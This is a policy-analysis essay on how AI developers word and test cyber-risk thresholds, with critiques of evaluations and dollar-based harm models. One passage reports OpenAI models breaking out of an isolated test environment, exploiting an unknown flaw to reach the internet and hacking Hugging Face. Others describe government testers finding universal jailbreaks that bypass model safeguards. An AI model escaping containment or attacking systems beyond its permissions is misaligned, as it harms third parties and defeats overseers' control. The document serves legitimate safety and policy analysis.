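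Stein-Perlman's other complaint was about elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who withholds useful tools, or lets a model give up early, may conclude that it is harmless even though an attacker could get much more out of it. Meta reported low scores on a set of cyber tests and concluded that language models were unlikely to change hacking much. When other researchers let the model reason step by step and use tools, its score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that.

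He also criticized Anthropic, which reported that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than an earlier model on three simulated networks but did not give the scores. Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous capabilities.

Nobody answered on behalf of OpenAI or Google in the online discussion of the post. One commenter defended high pass marks, arguing that the tests do not require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model that does well on them may be much less useful in practice. That is a fair reason to be wary of a high score, and also a reason for developers to explain how they interpret their scores, which is mainly what Stein-Perlman was asking for.

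He doubted that test results had much effect on what companies did. The GPT-5.3-Codex release is evidence against this, because test results led OpenAI to treat the model as High and introduce stronger safeguards against misuse.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

As a safety margin, Google sets an early-warning mark well below each of its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. If a model stays below the mark, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the threshold.

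Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the March version of the model solved 21 of 48 challenges on a broad cyber benchmark, including four of the 12 hard ones. In a separate set of tests of autonomous attacks, the model solved 86 of 102, but only one of the 13 hard ones. Google concluded that the model had passed the warning mark for its first level of cyber uplift but had not reached the level itself. It promised to test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

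Stein-Perlman did not think Google had shown this. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), he quoted its explanation that the model "still struggles with most of our hard challenges". He objected that Google did not say how many challenges a model would have to solve to reach the level, or how well human experts did. He also suspected that better tools would have raised the scores. Google understandably kept the model off the internet during the capture-the-flag tests for security reasons, but real attackers have no such restriction.

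The warning mark makes this omission more serious. Google can reasonably say that a model below the mark is well short of the threshold. Once a model passes the mark, Google needs other evidence that it has not reached the threshold, and "struggles with most" hard challenges is a vague standard.

The scores support Google's conclusion. A model that solved one hard autonomous challenge out of 13 does not look capable of severe damage. A few weeks later, Stein-Perlman wrote that Google's results were "low enough to suggest" the model was not dangerous, but repeated that Google had not disclosed its thresholds. He is better understood as criticising Google for not explaining its reasoning than as showing that its conclusion was wrong.

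Google reported less about the May version. It repeated only some of the cyber tests, and its summary gives no new result for autonomous attacks. On the broad benchmark, the model solved 22 of 48 challenges, one more than before, and again four of the hard ones. This small change supports Google's decision not to repeat all the tests. But Google was holding back its detailed technical report until the 2.5 series became generally available, so people could use a preview of a model that had set off a cyber warning before the full report was out.

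Google DeepMind published a separate report on how it had applied its framework to Gemini 3 Pro, which also passed the cyber warning mark. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed the mark too and was more capable at cyber tasks, according to an extract from its model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. Google again concluded that the model did not provide enough uplift to reach the threshold.

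For several releases, Google's models have passed the warning level but not the threshold. This could mean that the warning is giving Google plenty of time to prepare, as intended, or that Google is reluctant to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. Outsiders could tell more easily if Google published an explanation of what crossing it would look like.

### From Hugging Face to Astra

The argument about GPT-5.3-Codex resumed in a more serious form in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

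Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that OpenAI had escaped his group's complaint in February by claiming its model lacked long-range autonomy. He told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, that the models in the July attack "clearly" had it, and asked "so where are the safeguards now".

The attack makes the dispute about wording largely moot, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of the same thing five months earlier. The models reportedly worked independently for days, and at least one was already at High, so OpenAI seems to have needed the misalignment safeguards by July even under its own narrow reading. If it had them, they failed to stop the models from escaping.

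Johnston, Calvin and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also thought the models looked Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two levels.

Johnston acknowledged that OpenAI had room to disagree. One route to Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used would qualify. OpenAI might require a model to take deep control of an operating system, for example. The other route, a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, has no such condition, but OpenAI could dispute how novel the attack was or how well defended Hugging Face had been.

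OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Waiting for the facts was reasonable, but the answer mattered immediately because OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable standards for safeguards and security.

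Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the Critical label, and whether it planned to have safeguards that met a Critical standard before going further. These questions are useful for judging what OpenAI did with Astra, its next major model.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical, as the critics wanted, then released the model with restricted cyber functions. This was a clear improvement on July, when OpenAI would not say how it rated the models that had attacked Hugging Face.

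The decision on Astra did not settle that earlier question. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as separate developments that both made stronger monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. A critic who thought the July models were Critical could welcome the Astra rating and still believe that OpenAI had applied the threshold one model too late.

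The safeguards are harder to assess. OpenAI said it monitored Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training, and could interrupt dangerous activity. It also planned tests by government agencies and selected safety organizations, and recommended security controls to outside testers. These measures go well beyond the monitoring OpenAI had described for GPT-5.3-Codex, which could not stop harm in progress.

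Stein-Perlman pointed out in April 2025 that OpenAI had not decided what safeguards a Critical model would need. In the framework published that month, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting it in August 2026, when it announced that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI was therefore still deciding on its strictest safeguards while under pressure to release a model that might need them.

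The halt requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI must stop only until it has "specified" adequate standards, which it could do without implementing them. The separate rule on safeguards during development again lets OpenAI judge what is sufficient.

OpenAI says it used the framework to manage earlier transitions, such as preparing for High capability in biology in 2025. With Astra, the framework gave the company a public label for the model and a reason to restrict it. By the July critics' standard, this was a partial success, because they also wanted proper safeguards before development continued.

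Restricting a public model works only if users cannot get around the restrictions. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) raised this problem in April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and reserved sensitive cyber functions for vetted users. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the safeguards across many kinds of request. Transformer concluded that outsiders had "no idea" whether the protections were good enough.

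The institute had also bypassed the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, its method got prohibited answers to about 78% of the test requests. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that such methods were hard to find and that it would still detect and ban people who used them. That may be an acceptable risk for a model at the High threshold. The same argument needs much stronger evidence for a Critical model, because a successful jailbreak would give an attacker far more capability.

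## Researchers' comparison of how cyber thresholds are worded

Much of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 2.5 Pro was about wording, such as which models a rule covered or how much uplift was enough to reach a threshold. Researchers at METR and at the University of California, Berkeley, have compared the developers' frameworks, which makes it easier to see how common these problems are.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements each of 12 policies contains, but does not grade them.

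METR credits nine policies with capability thresholds, but only seven of them had a threshold for cyber. xAI's threshold for malicious use covered only biology and chemistry, and METR notes that Anthropic was still investigating cyber.

xAI's threshold did not measure capability either. xAI would release a model if it answered fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions, so a model could pass by refusing reliably, however much it knew. For cyberattacks, xAI explained that it relied on a basic refusal policy because outside tests showed its models were still worse at hacking than a human professional. That comes close to a threshold, since it implies that xAI would do more once a model matched a professional, but xAI promised only to reassess the risk.

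METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) also includes an example cyber threshold for developers to adapt. A model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer must protect the weights against most malicious attackers before it develops such a model. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of customers who want advanced hacking functions and monitor for criminal use. METR cautions that the template is not necessarily its idea of a perfect framework and that the safeguards might not be sufficient.

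METR's earlier *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* set the tier at attacks as sophisticated and large-scale as a nation-state's. METR gave examples such as a worm that causes $10–100 billion in damage, and warned that benchmark scores did not translate clearly into real-world harm.

The newer wording is much easier to test, since a developer can time human experts on a set of challenges and then give the model the same ones. But it is less closely tied to harm. A cryptography puzzle that takes an expert eight hours might be no use to a criminal, while an expert might break into a badly protected hospital in an afternoon.

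### The Berkeley criticisms

In a January 2026 paper published by Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Jackson and colleagues went further than METR and judged the wording. They started with the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments and collected the cyber provisions from the frameworks published by then. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published the frameworks they promised. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

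The researchers then broke the provisions into recurring elements, such as the attacker's skill, discovery of zero-days and automation of a whole attack. Developers shared many of these elements but interpreted them differently. The researchers named five faults that affect many of the thresholds: too much attention to novel attacks, yes-or-no cut-offs, vague wording, uncertainty about who is using the model, and unclear baselines for measuring uplift.

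The researchers' example of a novel attack is Meta's first outcome, in which a model breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish. They thought such an attack was unlikely for now and worried that developers watching for it would miss ordinary attacks becoming easier. The criminal who extorted 17 organizations in 2025, for example, looked for weak entry points and did not need a model that could defeat the best defences.

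The criticism is less fair to Meta's framework as a whole, because Meta's third outcome covers large-scale fraud, which requires no new hacking technique. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, six months after the paper came out, also weakened the criticism, because it was much closer to what Meta had in mind.

Critics object that cut-offs treat a model as dangerous on one side of a line and safe on the other, without estimating how likely harm is. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, but OpenAI does not specify how often the attacks must succeed. A model that succeeds in only one attempt out of 20 would still give an attacker who tried it on 100 similar targets a 99% chance of breaking into at least one, if the attempts were independent.

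OpenAI does consider consistency when it tests models, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex, so the problem is more with its published wording than with its practice. METR's eight-hour tier specifies a success rate, but a model that succeeded 49% of the time would still fall below it.

Vague wording is the easiest fault to find. Microsoft's High level requires "meaningful uplift" to attackers of low to medium skill. In a trial, 5% of such attackers might complete a disruptive attack without the model and 10% with it. One assessor could reasonably call that uplift meaningful because the success rate doubled, and another could disagree because 90% still failed.

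Some developers have used numbers in their thresholds. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs, and Meta refers to flaws that would take human experts at least a month to find. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important hacking tasks. It later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues do not know why.

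The researchers also complain that developers often leave it unclear whether they are assessing the model alone or the model used by a novice or an expert. A developer that tests without experts could underestimate what an expert would achieve with the model.

According to METR's extracts, Google's cyber threshold mentions no attacker, although its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns attackers with low to medium resources. Jackson and colleagues list Google among the developers concerned with highly skilled attackers, but nothing in the threshold they quote supports this. OpenAI's Critical level is clearer because it describes a model that has tools and works without human help.

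### Uplift compared with what?

Uplift is a difference, so its size depends on the baseline. A developer can compare an attacker who uses the new model with one who has no AI, or with one who uses last year's model. The table uses invented figures for an attacker's chance of breaking into one kind of network.

| Attacker's help | Chance of success | Gain over previous model | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
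| No AI | 2% | – | – |
| First model | 6% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second model | 10% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third model | 14% | 4 points | 12 points |

If a developer sets its threshold at a gain of five percentage points, the second model reaches it when compared with no AI. But if the developer compares each model only with the one before, no model ever reaches the threshold, even though the attacker is now seven times as likely to succeed as without AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing models this way can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

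Neither Google nor OpenAI names a baseline in its cyber threshold, although both do for other risks. Google's cyber threshold requires "additional expected harm" but does not state what the harm is additional to. In METR's extracts, Google measures a model's uplift for weapons of mass destruction against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the model with the tools available in 2021.

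Amazon does give a baseline. Its threshold requires uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", such as internet search. But if "tools" includes AI models that anyone can download, the baseline rises whenever somebody releases a better model.

Jackson and colleagues also claim that most frameworks compare new models with existing AI, but the cyber thresholds they quote do not support this. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, which invites such a comparison, and Amazon's wording allows it, but several others give no baseline. The complaint that developers have left themselves free to choose a baseline later is better supported.

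Existing AI is a sensible baseline for some decisions. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects few people. But this comparison measures only how much difference one release would make, not how dangerous AI-assisted hacking has become overall, so a developer would need to report both figures.

### A network of probabilities

Jackson and colleagues suggest modelling the risk with a Bayesian network rather than offering better wording for developers to copy. The network is a diagram of uncertain facts and the links between them. Each fact is a node with several possible states, each with a probability. An arrow from one node to another means the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second.

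The paper's example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malware. The nodes in its network include how well the AI writes and how well a company filters its email, and the final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The paper names the nodes but gives no probabilities for them.

A smaller version with three nodes shows how the calculation works: whether a message is expertly targeted, whether the filter stops it, and whether the employee clicks on it. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which people clicked on 54% of messages from a fully automated AI system, about the same as for human experts, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Suppose that half of all phishing messages reach the expert standard and that the filter stops 80% of messages, whatever their quality. Both of these figures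 are invented. The chance that an attempt ends in a click is then:

0.2 × (0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.066, or about 7%.

Suppose tests of a new model suggest that 90% of messages will reach the expert standard. Changing this figure alone raises the chance of a click to 10%. If expert messages are also harder to filter, the network needs an arrow from message quality to the filter. If the filter stops only 60% of expert messages, the chance of a click rises to about 20%.

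The calculation also works backwards. With the original figures, if an employee has clicked, the probability that the message was an expert one rises from 50% to 82%. Investigators could use a larger network in this way to work out the most likely causes of an attack.

Better defences also change the result. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected about 97% of phishing messages without any false alarms. A filter with that detection rate would reduce the original 7% to less than 1%. A threshold based only on how persuasively a model writes would not account for the effect of such filters.

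For a real threshold, the network would end in a set of risk levels, perhaps from low to intolerable. A developer could enter new test results and see how much closer the AI model had come to the intolerable level. The developer could also vary one node at a time to find out which capability or defence affected the risk most.

The numbers are hard to find because data on AI-assisted attacks is scarce and experts disagree. Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products. They also acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning a model's test results into probabilities, the step a developer would need most.

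Their phishing statistics come from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association that observed 274,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. Generative AI may well have contributed to the increase, but these two totals cannot show how much it contributed.

Researchers have used Bayesian networks for other rare accidents, including ship collisions and chain reactions in industrial plants, so scarce data does not rule out the method, but it does make the results hard to check. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a network by giving it only data from before the AI-run hacking campaigns of 2025 and seeing whether it would have predicted them.

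Even with a network, someone still has to decide that a 7% risk is tolerable and a 20% risk is not, and the researchers accept that this is a question for society rather than statistics. They also admit that their own sample threshold, which includes "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", keeps some of the faults they criticize. But a network would make the assumptions explicit. An outsider could then argue that the filter stops 60% of messages rather than 80%, which is more useful than arguing about the meaning of "meaningful".

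### The developers' collective position

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published the leading developers' shared view in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* on 13 February 2026. The report compares the thresholds of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers much of the same ground as the Berkeley paper but is not a reply to it.

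The Forum argues that fixed cyber thresholds are difficult to set because security keeps changing as people find new flaws and fix old ones. A skill that seems advanced today may become routine for defenders. The Forum also notes that attackers and defenders use the same skills.

This is a good argument for revising thresholds often but a weaker one for leaving them vague, because a developer could publish a precise threshold and update it every few months.

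The report identifies two core thresholds on which members are converging. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can complete whole attacks without human help.

The members' texts show less agreement than this suggests. Only Amazon and Microsoft refer to attackers of low or moderate skill, and only OpenAI and Meta explicitly describe automating an entire attack. Google's threshold mentions neither. The members agree more closely on zero-days, since all except Google refer to finding new flaws.

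The Forum recommends that developers combine several kinds of evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks test what a model can do alone, while controlled trials compare people who have the model with people who have other tools, such as a search engine. The Forum also recommends testing models on bottlenecks, the steps that currently hold attackers back, such as discovering a zero-day or moving through a network after breaking in.

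The Forum acknowledges weaknesses in these tests. A model may have seen the solutions to a challenge during training, and simulated networks often have no defenders. Developers also give their models different tools, which makes results hard to compare. The Forum does not know exactly what combination of evidence would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

The paper largely concedes the Berkeley point about vague wording. It accepts that "significant" is ambiguous, so developers have to use their own judgement, which makes companies harder to compare. It suggests that agreeing on a definition "may be useful" but does not propose one. It also notes that companies have not agreed on what counts as good security, which leaves terms such as "hardened" open to interpretation.

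The Forum has a substantive answer on cut-offs. It agrees that thresholds based on the likelihood and severity of harm would measure risk more directly, but considers them too hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain. Jackson and colleagues' unfilled phishing network supports this view. The Forum also points out that several frameworks have lower tiers, which prompt action well before the risk becomes intolerable. Microsoft's Medium level, for example, covers help with simple phishing, which also partly addresses the complaint about novel attacks.

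In its report, the Forum also wants developers to state their assumptions about attackers' abilities, from novices to state-backed groups, and it admits that frameworks generally neglect the most skilled. It raises a question absent from the Berkeley paper about whether to worry more about slightly helping thousands of novices or greatly helping one attacker. A threshold based on a single typical user could entirely miss the danger of slightly helping thousands.

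The Forum addresses baselines least. Its controlled trials would compare a model with non-AI tools, as Jackson and colleagues want. But its bottleneck tests compare the model with "other available baseline resources", and the Forum doesn't specify whether those include other AI models. It also suggests comparing new models with a reference model to see whether their capabilities have changed materially. That is a reasonable way to decide which models to test in full, but if the reference is always the latest model, small improvements could add up without triggering a full test. The Forum could prevent this by keeping the reference model fixed.

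Like the Berkeley paper, the Forum's report lists Anthropic's old description of dangerous cyber operations as a threshold. The Forum dates its list to January 2026. Anthropic removed that description from its policy on 24 February, 11 days after the Forum presented it as part of an emerging consensus.

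## An attempt to restate cyber thresholds as expected harm

Developers word their cyber thresholds so differently that it is hard to tell whether any two mean the same thing. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to make them comparable in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* by converting them into one unit, expected damage in dollars per year.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had already suggested in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that a developer could limit how much a model may increase the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage. They considered such a limit more principled than a capability threshold but harder to put into practice.

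Anterola and colleagues first compared the texts of three companies' frameworks. They found that Anthropic has no cyber threshold, that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's only level describe roughly the same harm, and that OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two. The second finding requires some interpretation, because Google DeepMind's threshold is defined by outcomes and OpenAI's by capabilities. Comparing them requires an estimate of how much damage a model with the skills OpenAI lists would do.

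### How the calculation works

The researchers divide cybercrime into ten pathways, each a type of attack by a type of attacker, such as ransomware against large companies. The yearly harm from one pathway is:

harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage in dollars when one does.

An attacker has to get through every stage of an attack, so P is itself a product:

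P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here k is the number of stages, and each p is the chance of passing a stage after passing all the earlier ones. For the takeover of a company's network, the researchers give a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of then running malicious code, a 65% chance of spreading to other machines, and so on for eight stages. The product is 8.4%. If AI raised the chance of spreading from 65% to 80% and changed nothing else, the product would rise to about 10%.

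The harm due to an AI model is the difference between a world with it and a world without it, added up over the pathways:

added harm = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Σ means "the sum over all pathways". The subscript 1 marks values with the AI model and 0 marks values without it.

The last step allows for who can use the model. The researchers multiply the added harm on each pathway by s, which depends on how the developer releases the model:

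s = A × C × T × D + L

A stands for attackers' access to the model, C for how much of its capability survives the safeguards, T for how heavily attackers can use it, D for how often misuse escapes detection, and L for leakage, such as theft of the weights. The reference case, with s equal to 1, is a public API, which lets any customer's software use the model. For weights that anyone can download, s is 2, because users can copy the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards.

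### One pathway worked through

For ransomware against large companies, the researchers assume that without the AI model there would be 50,000 attempts a year, half would succeed, and each success would cost $4 million. The total is $100 billion a year.

They then suppose that criminals get a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They assume that it leads to 10% more attempts and that 60% of the extra attempts succeed. The 60% comes from a simulated 32-step network takeover called TLO, which Mythos Preview completed in six runs out of ten. With a public API, the added harm is:

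0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million × 1 = $12 billion a year

If the developer instead offers the same AI model only to vetted customers, the researchers set s at 0.009 for this pathway, and the $12 billion falls to $108 million.

| Release condition | s for this pathway | Added harm, this pathway | Added harm, all ten pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
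| Public API | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $108 million | $320 million |
| Internal use only | about 0 | about 0 | under $10 million |

A threshold based only on capability misses this effect, and capturing it is the method's most useful feature. The effect also complicates one of the researchers' arguments, which compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and brought in safeguards, whereas Mythos Preview, which did better on TLO, triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy. The researchers treat this as a drawback of having no threshold.

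But Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to invited organizations, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and restricted its sensitive cyber functions. If these count as "vetted customers only" and "public API with safety filters", the researchers' figures put expected harm at about $320 million a year for Mythos Preview and about $33 billion a year for GPT-5.5. By that measure, Anthropic's release was much safer, even though Anthropic has no cyber threshold and its policy did not require it to limit access.

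The $12 billion also leaves out any improvement by the criminals behind the original 50,000 attempts, because it covers only the extra attempts. If those criminals used the AI model too, and their success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, the added harm on this pathway would be $32 billion. Counting the same effect on the other pathways where the researchers expect AI to raise success rates would lift the public API total from $68 billion to about $164 billion. That is an upper limit, since not every criminal would adopt the model, but most developers' thresholds are about this kind of uplift.

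### Where the $500 billion comes from

Without the AI model, harm on the ten pathways totals $500 billion a year. The researchers took that figure from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a GovAI report written to help developers set thresholds. Published estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 of them and built their own from three parts: about $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs for businesses and institutions, and $100 billion spent on defence. Their 90% interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

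The business part of the estimate shows how much judgement is involved. In a British government survey, 43% of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% came to some harm, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That works out at $726 per British business. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this to allow for other incidents, a factor they acknowledge is a guess. They then multiply by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to extend the estimate from Britain to the world. The result is a little under $180 billion, which they report as roughly $200 billion.

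The FBI's figure for 2024 is only $16.6 billion. It covers losses that victims reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and most of those victims are American. It also leaves out most of the cost of cleaning up and all spending on defence. If only a tenth of losses are reported, and if losses elsewhere are in proportion to the size of the economy, the global figure is:

$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 = about $631 billion

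Lukosiute and colleagues have low to moderate confidence in this calculation. People who lose a lot may be more likely to report it, in which case multiplying by ten would overstate the total. If victims reported 90% of losses, the total would be about $70 billion. The FBI's figure is therefore compatible with the $500 billion estimate, but also with a much smaller one.

Nobody could check the added harm against later crime figures either. The $67.9 billion for a public API would raise the baseline by about 14%. Losses reported to the FBI grew by about 26% in one year, to $20.877 billion in 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026), and nobody can say how much of that growth was due to AI. Lukosiute and colleagues accept that the data are too poor to show an AI-driven increase directly.

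Anterola and colleagues also spread the whole $500 billion over successful attacks, although a fifth of it is spending on defence, which companies pay for whether or not anyone attacks them. They give investment fraud no pathway of its own, though it is the largest category in the FBI's 2025 IC3 figures, at $8.6 billion.

### How far to trust the inputs

Anterola and colleagues call their parameters illustrative priors, meaning starting guesses that better evidence should replace. They chose the values for the ten pathways so that the total harm would be $500 billion. If the estimate for one pathway is too high, the estimate for another must be too low, and the calculation doesn't show which ones are wrong.

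The baseline estimate for ransomware is probably too high. The two ransomware pathways, for large and small companies, account for $155 billion of the baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of calculation for one ransomware scenario. It assumes that ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of damage per success, which comes to $102 million a year.

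Barrett and colleagues then checked their figures against what criminals earn. Their estimate of the groups' income, scaled up to the whole ransomware trade, is about $600 million a year. That is reasonably close to the $813 million in ransoms that the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. Their damage estimate, scaled up the same way, comes to about $3 billion, a fiftieth of the $155 billion. The comparison is rough, partly because the pathway for large companies includes other kinds of network takeover. Recorded losses are too incomplete to resolve the difference. Security Point Break (2026) reports that American victims told the FBI of only $32.3 million in ransomware losses in 2025, but many left out downtime and repairs. Still, differences in definition are unlikely to explain a fiftyfold gap.

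The chance of success is just as uncertain. Multiplying the probabilities for the eight stages of a network takeover gives 8.4%, but the researchers used the 60% from TLO in their totals. They acknowledge that the two figures estimate the same quantity and differ about sevenfold, but they do not resolve the difference. Using 8.4% would reduce the $12 billion in the worked example to $1.7 billion.

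There are good reasons to doubt the higher figure. TLO is a simulation, and completing it does not show that a model could break into a real company while security staff look for it and cut off its access. The scenario also ends once the model controls the network, whereas a ransomware gang still has to get paid. But 8.4% may be too low for future models, because the researchers took the stage probabilities from Barrett and colleagues' study of ransomware against smaller firms.

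The choice between 8.4% and 60% affects the total less than one might expect. Of the $67.9 billion, $49.65 billion comes from four pathways involving less skilled attackers, such as phishing and common malware, which the TLO result doesn't affect. An AI model that never completed TLO would still add $49.9 billion a year, and one at the level of GPT-5.5, which completed it twice in ten runs, would add $55.9 billion. Most of the estimated harm therefore rests on assumptions about low-skill attacks, and the measured difference in hacking ability between weak and strong models changes the total by about a third.

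A model at OpenAI's Critical level would be even harder to pick out. The pathways closest to that level, such as chains of zero-days used against hardened organizations, contribute only about $0.25 billion. Even if the newcomers on these pathways succeeded as often as today's elite attackers, the contribution would be only $3.6 billion, unless the model also greatly increased the number of attacks. The researchers admit it might, because software can attack at machine speed.

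They also leave out AI's benefits to defenders, which are probably greatest against phishing and common malware, where the estimated harm is concentrated. If better defences cancelled 75% of the added harm on the four low-skill pathways, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

### A year of small crimes or one disaster

The researchers judge whether the added harm is acceptable by comparing it with $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53. The law applies that figure to damage from a single incident, while the researchers' totals cover a whole year and consist mostly of small crimes. They say they use the figure only as an order of magnitude, and that exceeding it does not mean a model has met the legal definition.

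Whether a model crosses the $1 billion threshold depends on whether harm is counted per year or per incident. Over a year, $1 billion is 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline, so almost any AI model that is useful to criminals will exceed it. The same inputs give the opposite result when harm is counted per incident. Only two of the ten pathways cost more than $1 billion per success on average: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and compromise of systems on a national scale, at $10 billion. On the researchers' figures, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add one successful attack of these kinds about every 380 years.

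That number is no more reliable than the others. Under the baseline, about seven such attacks already succeed every year, which looks far too many. For comparison, Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that WannaCry, a notorious computer worm, cost at most $10 billion.

The same confusion appears in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts. One anonymous participant wrote that attacks involving AI already did far more than $20 billion of damage a year, the level that counted as catastrophic. This counts the combined losses from separate attacks as one catastrophe. A developer might reasonably worry about the yearly total, a single disaster, or both, but each needs its own threshold.

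GovAI has since tried the other approach in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which models one kind of disaster, a worm like WannaCry or NotPetya that destroys data as it spreads. Its main finding is that the chief obstacle for attackers is making "elite exploits", which spread through widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. This gives developers a specific skill to test for, unlike a total for all cybercrime. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a related warning against settling too early on simplified risk scores when one risk may involve many related scenarios.

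### The proposed floor

The researchers propose a series of levels, from help with multi-step attacks, through finding vulnerabilities without human help, to breaking into hardened targets from start to finish. At the lowest level, a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete TLO at all. The researchers do not derive this minimum threshold from the dollar figures. No model had completed TLO before 2026, and they say the change since then would justify the threshold even if their harm estimates turned out to be wrong.

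The test gives the model a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) and a standard set of tools, and the testers announce the number of runs in advance. Success rates keep rising as models get more tokens, with no sign yet of levelling off, so a model that fails with 100 million might succeed for an attacker, who can use as many as he likes.

The researchers did not want a single lucky run to decide the result, so their rule applies only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But they used a Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so a single lucky run is still enough to meet this condition. For example, one success in ten runs gives a 95% interval that starts at about 0.25%.

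It also means that the outcome depends partly on the number of runs. A model that completes TLO 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of reaching the floor in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred. Requiring the lower end to be above, say, 5% would fix this. Mythos Preview would then reach the floor with its six successes in ten runs, and GPT-5.5 would not with its two. The researchers rejected a fixed percentage because any value is open to dispute. That is true, but their rule also implies a percentage, which changes with the number of runs.

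Reaching the floor would prompt a closer look at who could use the model and how well the safeguards worked, but it would not stop a company from releasing the model. To bring expected harm from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public API gives them.

To show that it had done so, the company would need to give auditors evidence on:

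- how often impostors pass its identity checks
- how often misuse gets past its monitoring
- how well the model resists jailbreaks
- how often criminals take over customers' accounts
- whether attackers can buy access through front companies
- how well it protects the weights

Much of this may not be public for any company. The researchers' values of s are guesses, and the favourable result for vetted customers depends on them. The researchers assume that vetting leaves between 0.1% and 0.5% of the public exposure on the four low-skill pathways. If it left 2%, the added harm would be about $1.2 billion instead of $320 million, and vetted access would also fail the test.

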